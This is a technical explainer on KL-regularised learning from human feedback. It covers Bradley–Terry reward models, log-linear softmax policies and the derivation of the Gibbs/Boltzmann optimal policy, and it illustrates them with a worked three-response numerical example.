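# Gibbs and Boltzmann policies in KL-regularised learning from human feedback

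## From human comparisons to a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that use people's judgements of a language model's answers to adjust the model after its initial training. In the standard version, people compare answers, developers fit a scoring function to the comparisons, and a training algorithm changes the model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the changed model close to the starting model. With the usual penalty, the best possible result has an exact formula, which multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by an exponential of the answer's score and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Researchers call this distribution a Gibbs or Boltzmann policy.

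### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the whole text the model sends back. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. The policy π(y|x) is the distribution over whole responses. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions in different states. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that many RLHF methods simplify the reinforcement learning problem to a contextual bandit, in which the model gives one response to each prompt, the response earns one reward, and nothing carries over to the next prompt.

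Before using any comparisons, developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy π_ref. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some developers use the pretrained model instead.

A real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, but three are enough for a running example. Suppose a prompt allows only the responses A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it produces A, the worst response, half the time.

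### Why people compare answers

The survey by Liu and colleagues uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person judging preferred this second answer. Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch.

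Comparing responses is also easier than scoring them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores on an absolute scale. In their synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. They asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank four to nine responses at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

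The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled samples themselves, they agreed on the best of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Because labellers disagree, a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already worked on it in the 1920s as a way of rating players in tournaments. It supposes that each response has a reward r(x,y), and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

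P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 as the gap grows. In the running example, C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.88, while B beats A, and C beats B, with probability σ(1) = 0.73. Each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, so the odds of C over A are e², or about 7.39 to 1.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that a single reward function determines the preference probabilities for every pair. The odds for B against A and for C against B therefore fix the odds for C against A, and the model rules out cycles in which most people prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also analyses a general preference model, which gives each pair its own probability and so allows cycles. Bradley–Terry is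 a special case of this model.

One way to justify the logistic function is to assume that a labeller perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks whichever looks higher. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the Bradley–Terry formula, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens the reward to a chess player's Elo rating, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. On the chess scale, 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so one unit of reward is worth about 174 points.

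Neither story shows that people choose this way. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation, since real labels also reflect tiredness, the labelling instructions and disagreement about values. Under the model, a labeller's error rate approaches zero as the reward gap grows, but people make careless mistakes on easy pairs too. Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents in simulated robotics and Atari games from comparisons of short video clips, therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. This lowers C's chance of beating A from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every probability at 0.95.

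The reward gaps in the running example are about the right size for real data. Two independent labellers who share its rewards would agree on A against C 79% of the time and on A against B 61% of the time. If every pair had the same gap, the 73% agreement among the InstructGPT labellers would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

### Fitting the reward model

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers work backwards from the labels by maximum likelihood: they look for the rewards under which the labels actually collected would have been most probable. For a single comparison with winner y_w and loser y_l, that means making the loss

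−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

small, and training minimises its average over the dataset. Suppose 100 labellers compare A with C and 88 choose C. The best-fitting gap is log(88/12), or 1.99, very close to the true value of 2. At a gap of 2, each label for C costs 0.13 and each label for A costs 2.13, and the twelve dissenters are what stop the fitted gap from growing without limit.

Hardly any response appears twice in real text, so the reward has to be a function that generalises to new responses rather than a table with one entry per response. Developers take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. If only that last layer is trainable, the fit is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, but training usually adjusts the whole network. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe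 from NVIDIA, describes a reward model built this way from a 72-billion-parameter language model and trained on 82,000 preference pairs in a single pass.

What the reward model can learn depends heavily on which pairs of responses people compared. Zhao observes that if every losing response was plainly bad, the model may learn crude distinctions of format or refusal but little about subtle factual errors.

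Comparisons also do not determine the zero point of the reward. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 for A, B and C predict exactly the same choices as 0, 1 and 2, and the shift can differ from prompt to prompt, so a raw score of 7 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The data do constrain the size of the gaps, since doubling them would raise C's chance of beating A from 0.88 to 0.98.

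### Maximising the reward with a KL penalty

The second stage changes the policy. If the only goal were to maximise expected reward, the best policy in the running example would always give C. That would be fine if the rewards were right, but a reward model is fitted only to the kinds of response that people compared. A policy that moves far from them can produce text that the model wrongly scores highly. Ziegler and colleagues expected unconstrained optimisation to produce incoherent text even when a sentiment classifier replaced the human labeller.

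The standard remedy charges the policy for moving away from the reference. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions p and q it is

KL(p||q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

the average under p of the log of the ratio between them. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. It is not symmetric, so "distance" is a loose word for it. A policy that always gives C has a divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 from the reference policy. In the opposite direction the divergence is infinite, because the reference policy gives A and B some probability and the other policy gives them none.

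The regularised value of a policy is its expected reward minus β times this divergence, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E_x [ E_(y∼π) r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x)) ].

The developer chooses a positive KL coefficient β, which determines how strongly the objective penalises a policy for moving away from the reference policy. The last three columns of this table give the regularised value of four policies for the running example.

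| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | KL from reference | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (reference) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.27 | 1.27 | 1.03 | −1.45 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 0.39 | −14.09 |

When β is small, the best of the four policies is to always give C. At β = 1 the best is a compromise that favours C but still gives A a fifth of the time, and at β = 10 it is the unchanged reference policy. The value of β means little without the reward's scale, because the objective subtracts β times a divergence from the expected reward. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

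There are too many possible responses to compute the divergence exactly, so the usual method samples a response from the policy and subtracts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from its reward. This gives the right penalty on average. Because the log of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, the penalty is also a sum of per-token terms, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it in that form.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy varied and within the region where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

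According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers using RLHF in production usually keep updating the preference data and the reward model as the policy changes, rather than fitting the reward once and then training the policy. Ziegler and colleagues found early evidence that this matters. On one summarisation task, their labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons to the one trained without them 71% of the time, though fresh comparisons made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

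Reward models are now one of several sources of reward. A program can check a mathematical answer, and a second language model can grade a response against a rubric. Preference reward models remain attractive for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the response (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). The open training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage that uses a preference reward model, but warns that Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score does not always mean a better response. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

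The KL penalty is optional. *Nemotron-Cascade* removes it entirely, including from the stage that uses its preference reward model. The Gibbs formula describes the best policy for the penalised objective, so it does not describe the optimum of a run without the penalty.

### The names softmax, Boltzmann and Gibbs

A softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. John Bridle named it in 1989, as a smooth version of "winner takes all". Applied to the rewards 0, 1 and 2, it gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and with only two scores it reduces to the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. The names Boltzmann and Gibbs come from physics. Ludwig Boltzmann, studying gases in 1868, found that a system in thermal equilibrium occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and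 k a constant. Josiah Willard Gibbs put the result in its modern general form in 1902. Energy corresponds to negative reward, since states with lower energy are more likely, and kT corresponds to β. The analogy fails in one respect, because a very hot system spreads evenly over its states, whereas a policy with a very large β approaches π_ref. Physicists also usually write β for 1/kT, the inverse of its meaning here. Liu and colleagues write τ for the KL coefficient, and Wu and colleagues use η = 1/β, so a larger η means a weaker penalty.

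## Softmax policies over feature scores

A softmax policy needs a score for every response. The simplest way to produce scores is to describe each response by a short list of numbers, its features, and add them up with weights. Let ψ(x,y) be the features of response y to prompt x, θ the weights, and θ·ψ(x,y) the weighted sum. The log-linear policy is

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x), where Z_θ(x) = Σ_y′ exp(θ·ψ(x,y′)).

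Some papers call it a linear softmax policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with a reward model that is also a weighted sum of features, though not necessarily the same features.

In the running example, suppose the first feature is 1 if a response answers the question and the second is 1 if it cites a source. A does neither (0,0), B answers without a source (1,0), and C does both (1,1). With weights (1,1), the scores equal the rewards, so the policy is the softmax of the rewards, which gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. All prompts share these two weights, so raising the second favours responses with sources on every prompt, including prompts for which nobody has compared answers.

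A second version of the class starts from the reference policy. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define it as

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·ψ(x,y)/β).

With β = 1 and the same weights, the probabilities become 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The reference policy shifts probability towards A, which it produces half the time. In effect, log π_ref(y|x) is one more feature, with a weight that training cannot change.

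If the reference policy is log-linear in the same features, the two versions coincide because the weights add. The reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to weights of about (−0.51, −0.41). Adding (1,1) gives (0.49, 0.59), and a plain softmax with those weights returns 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that multiplying a log-linear policy by exp(r/β) gives another log-linear policy if and only if the reward is a weighted sum of the same features plus a constant for each prompt. In this example, two features are enough to represent any distribution that gives all three responses some probability, but this is not guaranteed whenever there are fewer features than responses, as *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) points out.

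The reference policy also keeps the normalising constant finite. If responses can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many of them, and a plain softmax over bounded scores has an infinite normalising constant. Dong (2026), in *Notes on Uniform Policy Score Bounds and Lipschitz Continuity*, shows that the constant is finite when the exponentials of bounded scores multiply a base measure with a finite total. A reference policy is such a measure, since its probabilities sum to one.

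### Shifting and scaling the scores

Adding the same constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x doesn't change the policy. Each exponential is multiplied by e^(c(x)), and so is their sum, so the factor cancels. The scores therefore have no fixed zero point, just like the rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. For the same reason, a feature with the same value for every response to a prompt, such as the prompt's length, has no effect whatever its weight. Programmers use this property to prevent overflow by subtracting the largest score from every score before taking exponentials.

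Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the probabilities. A softmax with temperature T divides every score by T before exponentiating, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling all the weights. In the version with a reference policy, β replaces T. The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C for scores of 0, 1 and 2.

| Temperature (T or β) | Without a reference | With the reference 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
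|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.46, 0.31, 0.23 |

As the temperature rises, every exponent approaches 0, so every exponential approaches 1. The plain softmax therefore approaches the uniform distribution, and the softmax weighted by π_ref approaches π_ref.

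As the temperature falls to zero, all the probability goes to the best response. Subtracting the highest score from every score leaves the policy unchanged, but gives the best response an exponential of exactly 1 at any temperature. The other responses then have negative scores, so their exponentials vanish as the temperature falls. If several responses tie for best, the plain softmax splits the probability equally between them, and the version with a reference splits it in proportion to π_ref. At any temperature above zero, a response keeps some probability unless the reference policy gives it none.

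### The gradient of the log-probability

Training a log-linear policy means adjusting θ, so the basic quantity is the rate at which a response's log-probability changes with the weights. The log-probability is θ·ψ(x,y) − log Z_θ(x). The first term has gradient ψ(x,y). For the second, the chain rule gives

∇ log Z_θ(x) = Σ_y ψ(x,y) exp(θ·ψ(x,y)) / Z_θ(x) = E_(y∼π_θ) ψ(x,y),

which is the average of the features under the current policy. Hence

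∇ log π_θ(y|x) = ψ(x,y) − E_(y′∼π_θ) ψ(x,y′).

Training makes a response more likely by raising the weights of features it has more of than the policy's average response, and lowering the weights of those it has less of. At weights (1,1) the average features are (0.91, 0.67), so the gradient for B is (0.09, −0.67). Most responses already answer the question, so training makes B more likely mainly by lowering the weight on sources.

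In maximum likelihood fitting, the gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over a set of example responses, is the average features of the examples minus the average features of the policy. Fitting stops when the two averages are equal. For example, if the responses A, B and C appear in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average features are (0.5, 0.2), and the weights that match them are those of the reference policy, (−0.51, −0.41).

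Differentiating log Z_θ(x) a second time gives the covariance matrix of the features. Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇ log π_θ, the derivative of the average of feature i with respect to weight j is

Σ_y ψ_i π_θ (ψ_j − E ψ_j) = Cov(ψ_i, ψ_j).

At weights (1,1), the variances of the two features are 0.08 and 0.22, and their covariance is 0.06. Raising the second weight slightly therefore raises the share of responses with a source at a rate of 0.22. It also raises the share of responses that answer the question, at a rate of 0.06, because in this example every response with a source also answers the question.

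A covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, so log Z_θ(x) is convex in the weights and the log-likelihood is concave. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum. Adding a temperature T introduces a factor of 1/T in the gradient and 1/T² in the covariance. Dong shows that if no feature vector is longer than B, then for all weights the gradient has length at most 2B/T and changes at a rate of at most B²/T². Proofs that training converges often need such bounds. Low temperatures are awkward because halving T quadruples the second bound.

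Expected reward is not concave in θ, even for a log-linear policy, and its gradient is the covariance between the reward and the features. Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and 102 responses, each with its own weight. The best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/16. The second-best has reward 0.8 and starts with probability 1/3, and the other hundred have reward zero. The derivative of expected reward with respect to a response's weight is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average. This is 0.04 for the best response and 0.16 for the second-best, so the second-best response's weight rises nearly four times as fast. As a result, the best response loses probability at first, even though expected reward rises. With exact gradients, a learning rate of 1 and a weak KL penalty, training took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99.

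### How averages change as β falls

The same calculation works when the weights are fixed and only β changes. The policy π_β proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) is also the best policy under the KL penalty. Its log-probability is log π_ref + r/β − log Z(x), and the derivative of this with respect to 1/β is r(x,y) − E r, the response's reward minus the current average. So as 1/β rises, responses with rewards above the current average gain probability and those below it lose probability. In the table, B has a reward of 1, so its probability rises while the average is below 1 and falls once the average exceeds 1. It goes from 0.30 under the reference policy to 0.32 at β = 2 and 0.16 at β = 0.5.

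Now take any quantity f(x,y) that has a value for each response. Multiplying f by the change in each probability and adding up gives

d E[f] / d(1/β) = Σ_y f π_β (r − E r) = Cov(f, r),

with the average and the covariance both under π_β. If f is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, so expected reward never falls as the penalty weakens. But f can equally be something nobody meant to reward. Suppose A, B and C are 50, 120 and 100 words long. Under the reference policy the average length is 81 words, and its covariance with the reward is 19.3, so length starts to climb at 19.3 words per unit of 1/β. It reaches 97 words at β = 1 and 101 at β = 0.5, then drifts back towards the 100 words of C. By then A is rare, and among the responses that remain the longer one has the lower reward, so the covariance has changed sign.

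*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a formula for the whole change in the average of f from π_ref to π_β. The change equals the covariance of f with exp(r/β), divided by Z(x), with both computed under π_ref. For length at β = 1 this gives 44.4/2.79, or 15.9 words, which is the rise from 81 to 97. One can estimate the change from samples of the reference policy without training anything, although at small β a few high-reward samples will dominate the estimate.

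The distance from the reference policy follows a similar rule. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that as 1/β increases, the KL divergence of π_β from π_ref rises at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward. Near the reference policy that rate is close to zero, while expected reward is already rising, so the first gains in reward add little divergence. In the running example, going from the reference policy to β = 1 adds 0.65 to the expected reward and 0.32 to the divergence. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds another 0.41 to the expected reward and 0.59 to the divergence. Dividing the rate for divergence by the rate for expected reward gives 1/β, so a small increase in expected reward raises the divergence by about 1/β times as much.

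### Maximum entropy

One reason to use exponentials, rather than another function, to turn scores into probabilities is the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known averages, on the grounds that any other choice assumes information nobody has. Entropy is H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y), and it is largest when q is uniform.

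Textbooks usually derive the result with Lagrange multipliers. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Take a log-linear policy π_θ and any other distribution q with the same average features, and drop x from the notation. Since log π_θ(y) = θ·ψ(y) − log Z_θ, its average depends only on the average features, so it is the same under q as under π_θ:

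−Σ q(y) log π_θ(y) = −Σ π_θ(y) log π_θ(y) = H(π_θ).

By the definition of KL divergence, the left-hand side is also H(q) + KL(q||π_θ). Therefore

H(π_θ) = H(q) + KL(q||π_θ),

and H(π_θ) exceeds H(q) unless q and π_θ are the same.

We can check this numerically with the total score as the only feature. The softmax with probabilities 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 has an average score of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83. A policy that never gives B can reach the same average with 0.21 on A and 0.79 on C, but its entropy is 0.52. A policy that never gives A reaches it with 0.42 on B and 0.58 on C, and its entropy is 0.68.

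The argument assumes that some θ produces the required averages. No finite θ gives an average score of exactly 2, for example, because that would require always giving C, which a softmax only approaches as its weights grow without limit. The argument also takes the features as given, and maximising plain entropy means treating all responses as equally plausible before the averages are fixed. This is a poor assumption for text, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. Dymetman's version allows any base distribution in place of the uniform one. Among distributions with the same fixed average features, the one closest to π_ref in KL divergence is π_ref multiplied by exp(θ·ψ) and renormalised. So among all policies with an expected reward of 1.35 in the running example, the one with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 has the smallest divergence from the reference policy.

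### Luce's choice rule and Boltzmann exploration

Researchers used the softmax as a model of choice long before anyone combined it with a KL penalty. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an assumption about how choices from long and short menus are related. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states the assumption as follows: the probability of choosing an item from a long menu equals the probability that the choice falls within a shorter menu drawn from it, times the probability of choosing the item from that shorter menu. In the running example, the plain softmax picks B or C with probability 0.91, and picks C from those two alone with probability 0.73. The product is 0.67, which matches the probability of picking C from the full menu.

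Luce's axiom is equivalent to requiring that the odds between two items not depend on which other items are available. If every item also has some chance of winning any pairwise choice, the probabilities must be a softmax of some set of scores. Each item's score can be the logarithm of its odds against a fixed reference item.

The axiom fails for near-duplicates. Adding a reworded copy of C with the same score to the menu raises the combined probability of the two copies under the plain softmax to 0.80, up from 0.67 for C alone, although nothing of substance has changed. Economists illustrate the same problem with a red bus and a blue bus. It would be serious for language, where a single answer can be worded in many ways. The version with a reference policy avoids it as long as π_ref divides an answer's probability among its wordings. For example, if the two copies of C have reference probabilities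 of 0.1 each, their combined probability stays at 0.53.

In reinforcement learning, the softmax became a way to explore. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, without knowing their average rewards. Boltzmann exploration picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(μ̂/T), where μ̂ is the arm's average observed reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces early uses to work by Christopher Watkins in 1989 and others soon after. The formula matches a Gibbs policy with a uniform reference, but here T controls how much the learner experiments, and the formula isn't derived from a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

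*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) shows that when the temperature in Boltzmann exploration moves in only one direction, the learner either spends too long on inferior arms or can fail to find the best one. A schedule can avoid this only by relying on the gap between the arms and the number of rounds, which a learner rarely knows in advance. The problem arises because the rule does not account for how uncertain each estimate is, so an average of 0.5 from two trials counts as much as one from two thousand. The paper instead gives each arm its own temperature, which depends on the uncertainty of that arm's estimate.

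Smoothness can be an advantage, though. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) studies learners that fit a linear model to rewards that are not linear. The choice probabilities of LinUCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated reward and takes the arm with the highest total, may never settle. Those of Boltzmann exploration settle if the temperature is high enough, because a small change in the estimates then makes only a small change in the probabilities.

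### From linear scores to a language model

The last step of a neural language model is a log-linear policy. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, which serves as the features. The last layer holds a weight vector for each token, takes its dot product with the hidden state to get a score, and applies a softmax to the scores. If training changes only the last layer, the features stay fixed and the distribution over the next token is exactly log-linear.

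When everything in a language model is frozen except the last layer, the log-odds between two whole responses are not linear in the weights. The log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, and each token has its own normalising constant, which depends on the preceding text and the weights. These constants do not cancel between two responses. Foster and colleagues describe the log-linear class as rich enough to cover such a model, but this description needs some care when applied to whole responses. They also note that a log-linear policy over whole responses may have no explicit token-by-token form, even if π_ref does, so there may be no direct way to sample from it.

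A different argument brings the linear theory back as an approximation. If training moves the network's weights only slightly from their starting values θ_0, then

log π_θ(y|x) ≈ log π_ref(y|x) + (θ − θ_0)·∇ log π_ref(y|x),

where the gradient is with respect to the weights at θ_0. This is the version with a reference policy, and the features of a response are the gradient of its log-probability at the start of training. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that training after pretraining operates in it, and they offer their linear results as a starting point for the nonlinear case.

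Outside that regime, the features change during training. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) treats a general softmax policy with scores f_θ(x,y), which may come from a neural network. The gradient identity still holds with ∇f_θ in place of the features. But the second derivative of the log normalising constant now contains the average curvature of the scores as well as the covariance of ∇f_θ. This curvature can be negative, so the log normalising constant may not be convex, and the likelihood may have local maxima that are not global. Dong excludes learned features, nonlinear scores and learned temperatures from the bounds on the gradient.

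The rule that averages change at the rate Cov(f, r) still holds for any reward model, however complicated, because its derivation does not use θ. But the rule describes the exact policy π_β, and a network trained towards that policy may not reach it.

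## Why the KL penalty produces a Gibbs policy

The regularised value is an average over prompts, and a policy may use a different distribution for each one, so finding the best policy means solving a separate problem for every prompt. For a single prompt x, the problem is to choose the distribution π(·|x) that makes

E_(y∼π) r(x,y) − β KL(π(·|x) || π_ref(·|x))

as large as possible. The solution is the Gibbs policy

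π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) exp(r(x,y′)/β).

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* that the proof does not use the Bradley–Terry model. The result therefore also holds when the reward comes from a program that checks answers.

### The proof

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a short version of the argument. Drop x from the notation. The reward term and the penalty are both averages under π, so they combine into one:

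E_π r − β KL(π||π_ref) = −β E_π log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

By the definition of the Gibbs policy, the denominator inside the logarithm equals Z π*(y). Substituting this and taking the constant log Z out of the average gives

E_π r − β KL(π||π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*).

Changing π changes both the reward and the penalty on the left-hand side, but only the divergence from π* on the right-hand side, because β log Z is the same for every policy. Maximising the value therefore means minimising that divergence.

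Gibbs' inequality, the rule that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for equal distributions, completes the proof. It follows from the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and summing over the responses with p(y) > 0,

−KL(p||q) = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ q − 1 ≤ 0.

Equality requires q(y) = p(y) for each of these responses, which leaves q no probability to give to any others.

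So π* is the only maximiser, and the highest value is β log Z. Every other policy falls short of that value by β KL(π||π*).

### The best policy in the example

With β = 1, the calculation for the three responses is as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |

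The products add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the policy in the last column. Its expected reward is 1.350 and its divergence from the reference policy is 0.323, so its regularised value is 1.027, which equals log Z.

The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.7 and pays no penalty, so its shortfall is 0.327. The formula for the shortfall gives the same number. The logs of the ratios π_ref/π* for A, B and C are 1.027, 0.027 and −0.973, and their average under the reference policy is

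0.5 × 1.027 + 0.3 × 0.027 − 0.2 × 0.973 = 0.327.

A policy that always gives C has a value of 0.391, which is 0.637 (−log 0.529) below the optimum. The policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 is only 0.002 below the optimum.

A policy with a small shortfall is close to π*, but how close depends on β. Tomihari and Sato combine the shortfall formula with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL divergence. The probability that a policy with shortfall ε gives to any set of responses differs from the Gibbs policy's by at most √(ε/(2β)). For a shortfall of 0.01, the bound is 0.07 at β = 1 but 0.71 at β = 0.01. With a weak penalty, two training runs can therefore reach almost the same regularised value and still produce quite different text.

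At β = 0.5, the Gibbs policy assigns probabilities of 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801 to A, B and C. The next table shows how the optimum changes with β.

| β | Expected reward | KL from reference | Best value, β log Z | Shortfall of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.000 | 1.609 | 1.839 | 1.139 |
| 0.5 | 1.764 | 0.915 | 1.306 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 1.028 | 0.084 | 0.861 | 0.161 |
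| 10 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.731 | 0.031 |

The maximum of the regularised objective, β log Z, lies between the reference policy's expected reward and the highest reward. It approaches the first as β grows and the second as β falls to zero. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, call β log Z a certainty equivalent, which in economics means the sure payment that someone would value as highly as a gamble. Here the gamble is the chance to improve on the reference policy, subject to a KL penalty weighted by β.

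### Where the exponential comes from

The proof starts from the Gibbs policy and confirms that it is the best. Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for maximising under a constraint, lead to the formula without knowing it beforehand. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes this route. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the value unchanged, or the policy could still improve. Differentiating the regularised value shows that this happens when

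r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

is the same number for every response. Solving for π(y) turns the logarithm into an exponential. In the example at β = 1, this number is 1.027 for A, B and C alike, so it is β log Z.

Under the reference policy, the same expression is 0 for A and 2 for C, so moving probability from A to C raises the objective substantially. Moving 0.01 adds 0.02 to the expected reward and only 0.0003 to the divergence. As A becomes rarer, its log ratio falls without limit, and removing the last of its probability would increase the KL penalty by more than it increases the expected reward. The Gibbs policy therefore always gives A some probability.

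The direction of the divergence matters too. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also studies the penalty β KL(π_ref||π), with the two policies swapped. Its best policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 in the example, c is 2.353 and the probabilities are 0.212, 0.222 and 0.566. This policy gives both the best and the worst response more probability than the Gibbs policy does, at the expense of B. It has no exponential, and finding c requires solving an equation for each prompt.

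### When the formula holds

The normalising constant Z has to be finite. Suppose there is one response of each length, and the response with n tokens has reference probability 2^(−n) and reward n. Z is then the sum of (e^(1/β)/2)^n over all n, which is finite only if β is above 1/log 2, or about 1.44. At β = 1, a policy that always writes n tokens has an expected reward of n and a divergence of 0.69n, so its value is 0.31n. A longer response is always better, so there is no best policy. Heavy-tailed rewards can also make Z infinite. In practice, developers cap the length of responses, which leaves a finite number of them, so Z is finite as long as every reward is. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) assumes a finite vocabulary, bounded length and bounded rewards for this kind of reason.

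The Gibbs policy also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy, because any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which uses the same objective to model how brains plan, explicitly requires this of the policy.

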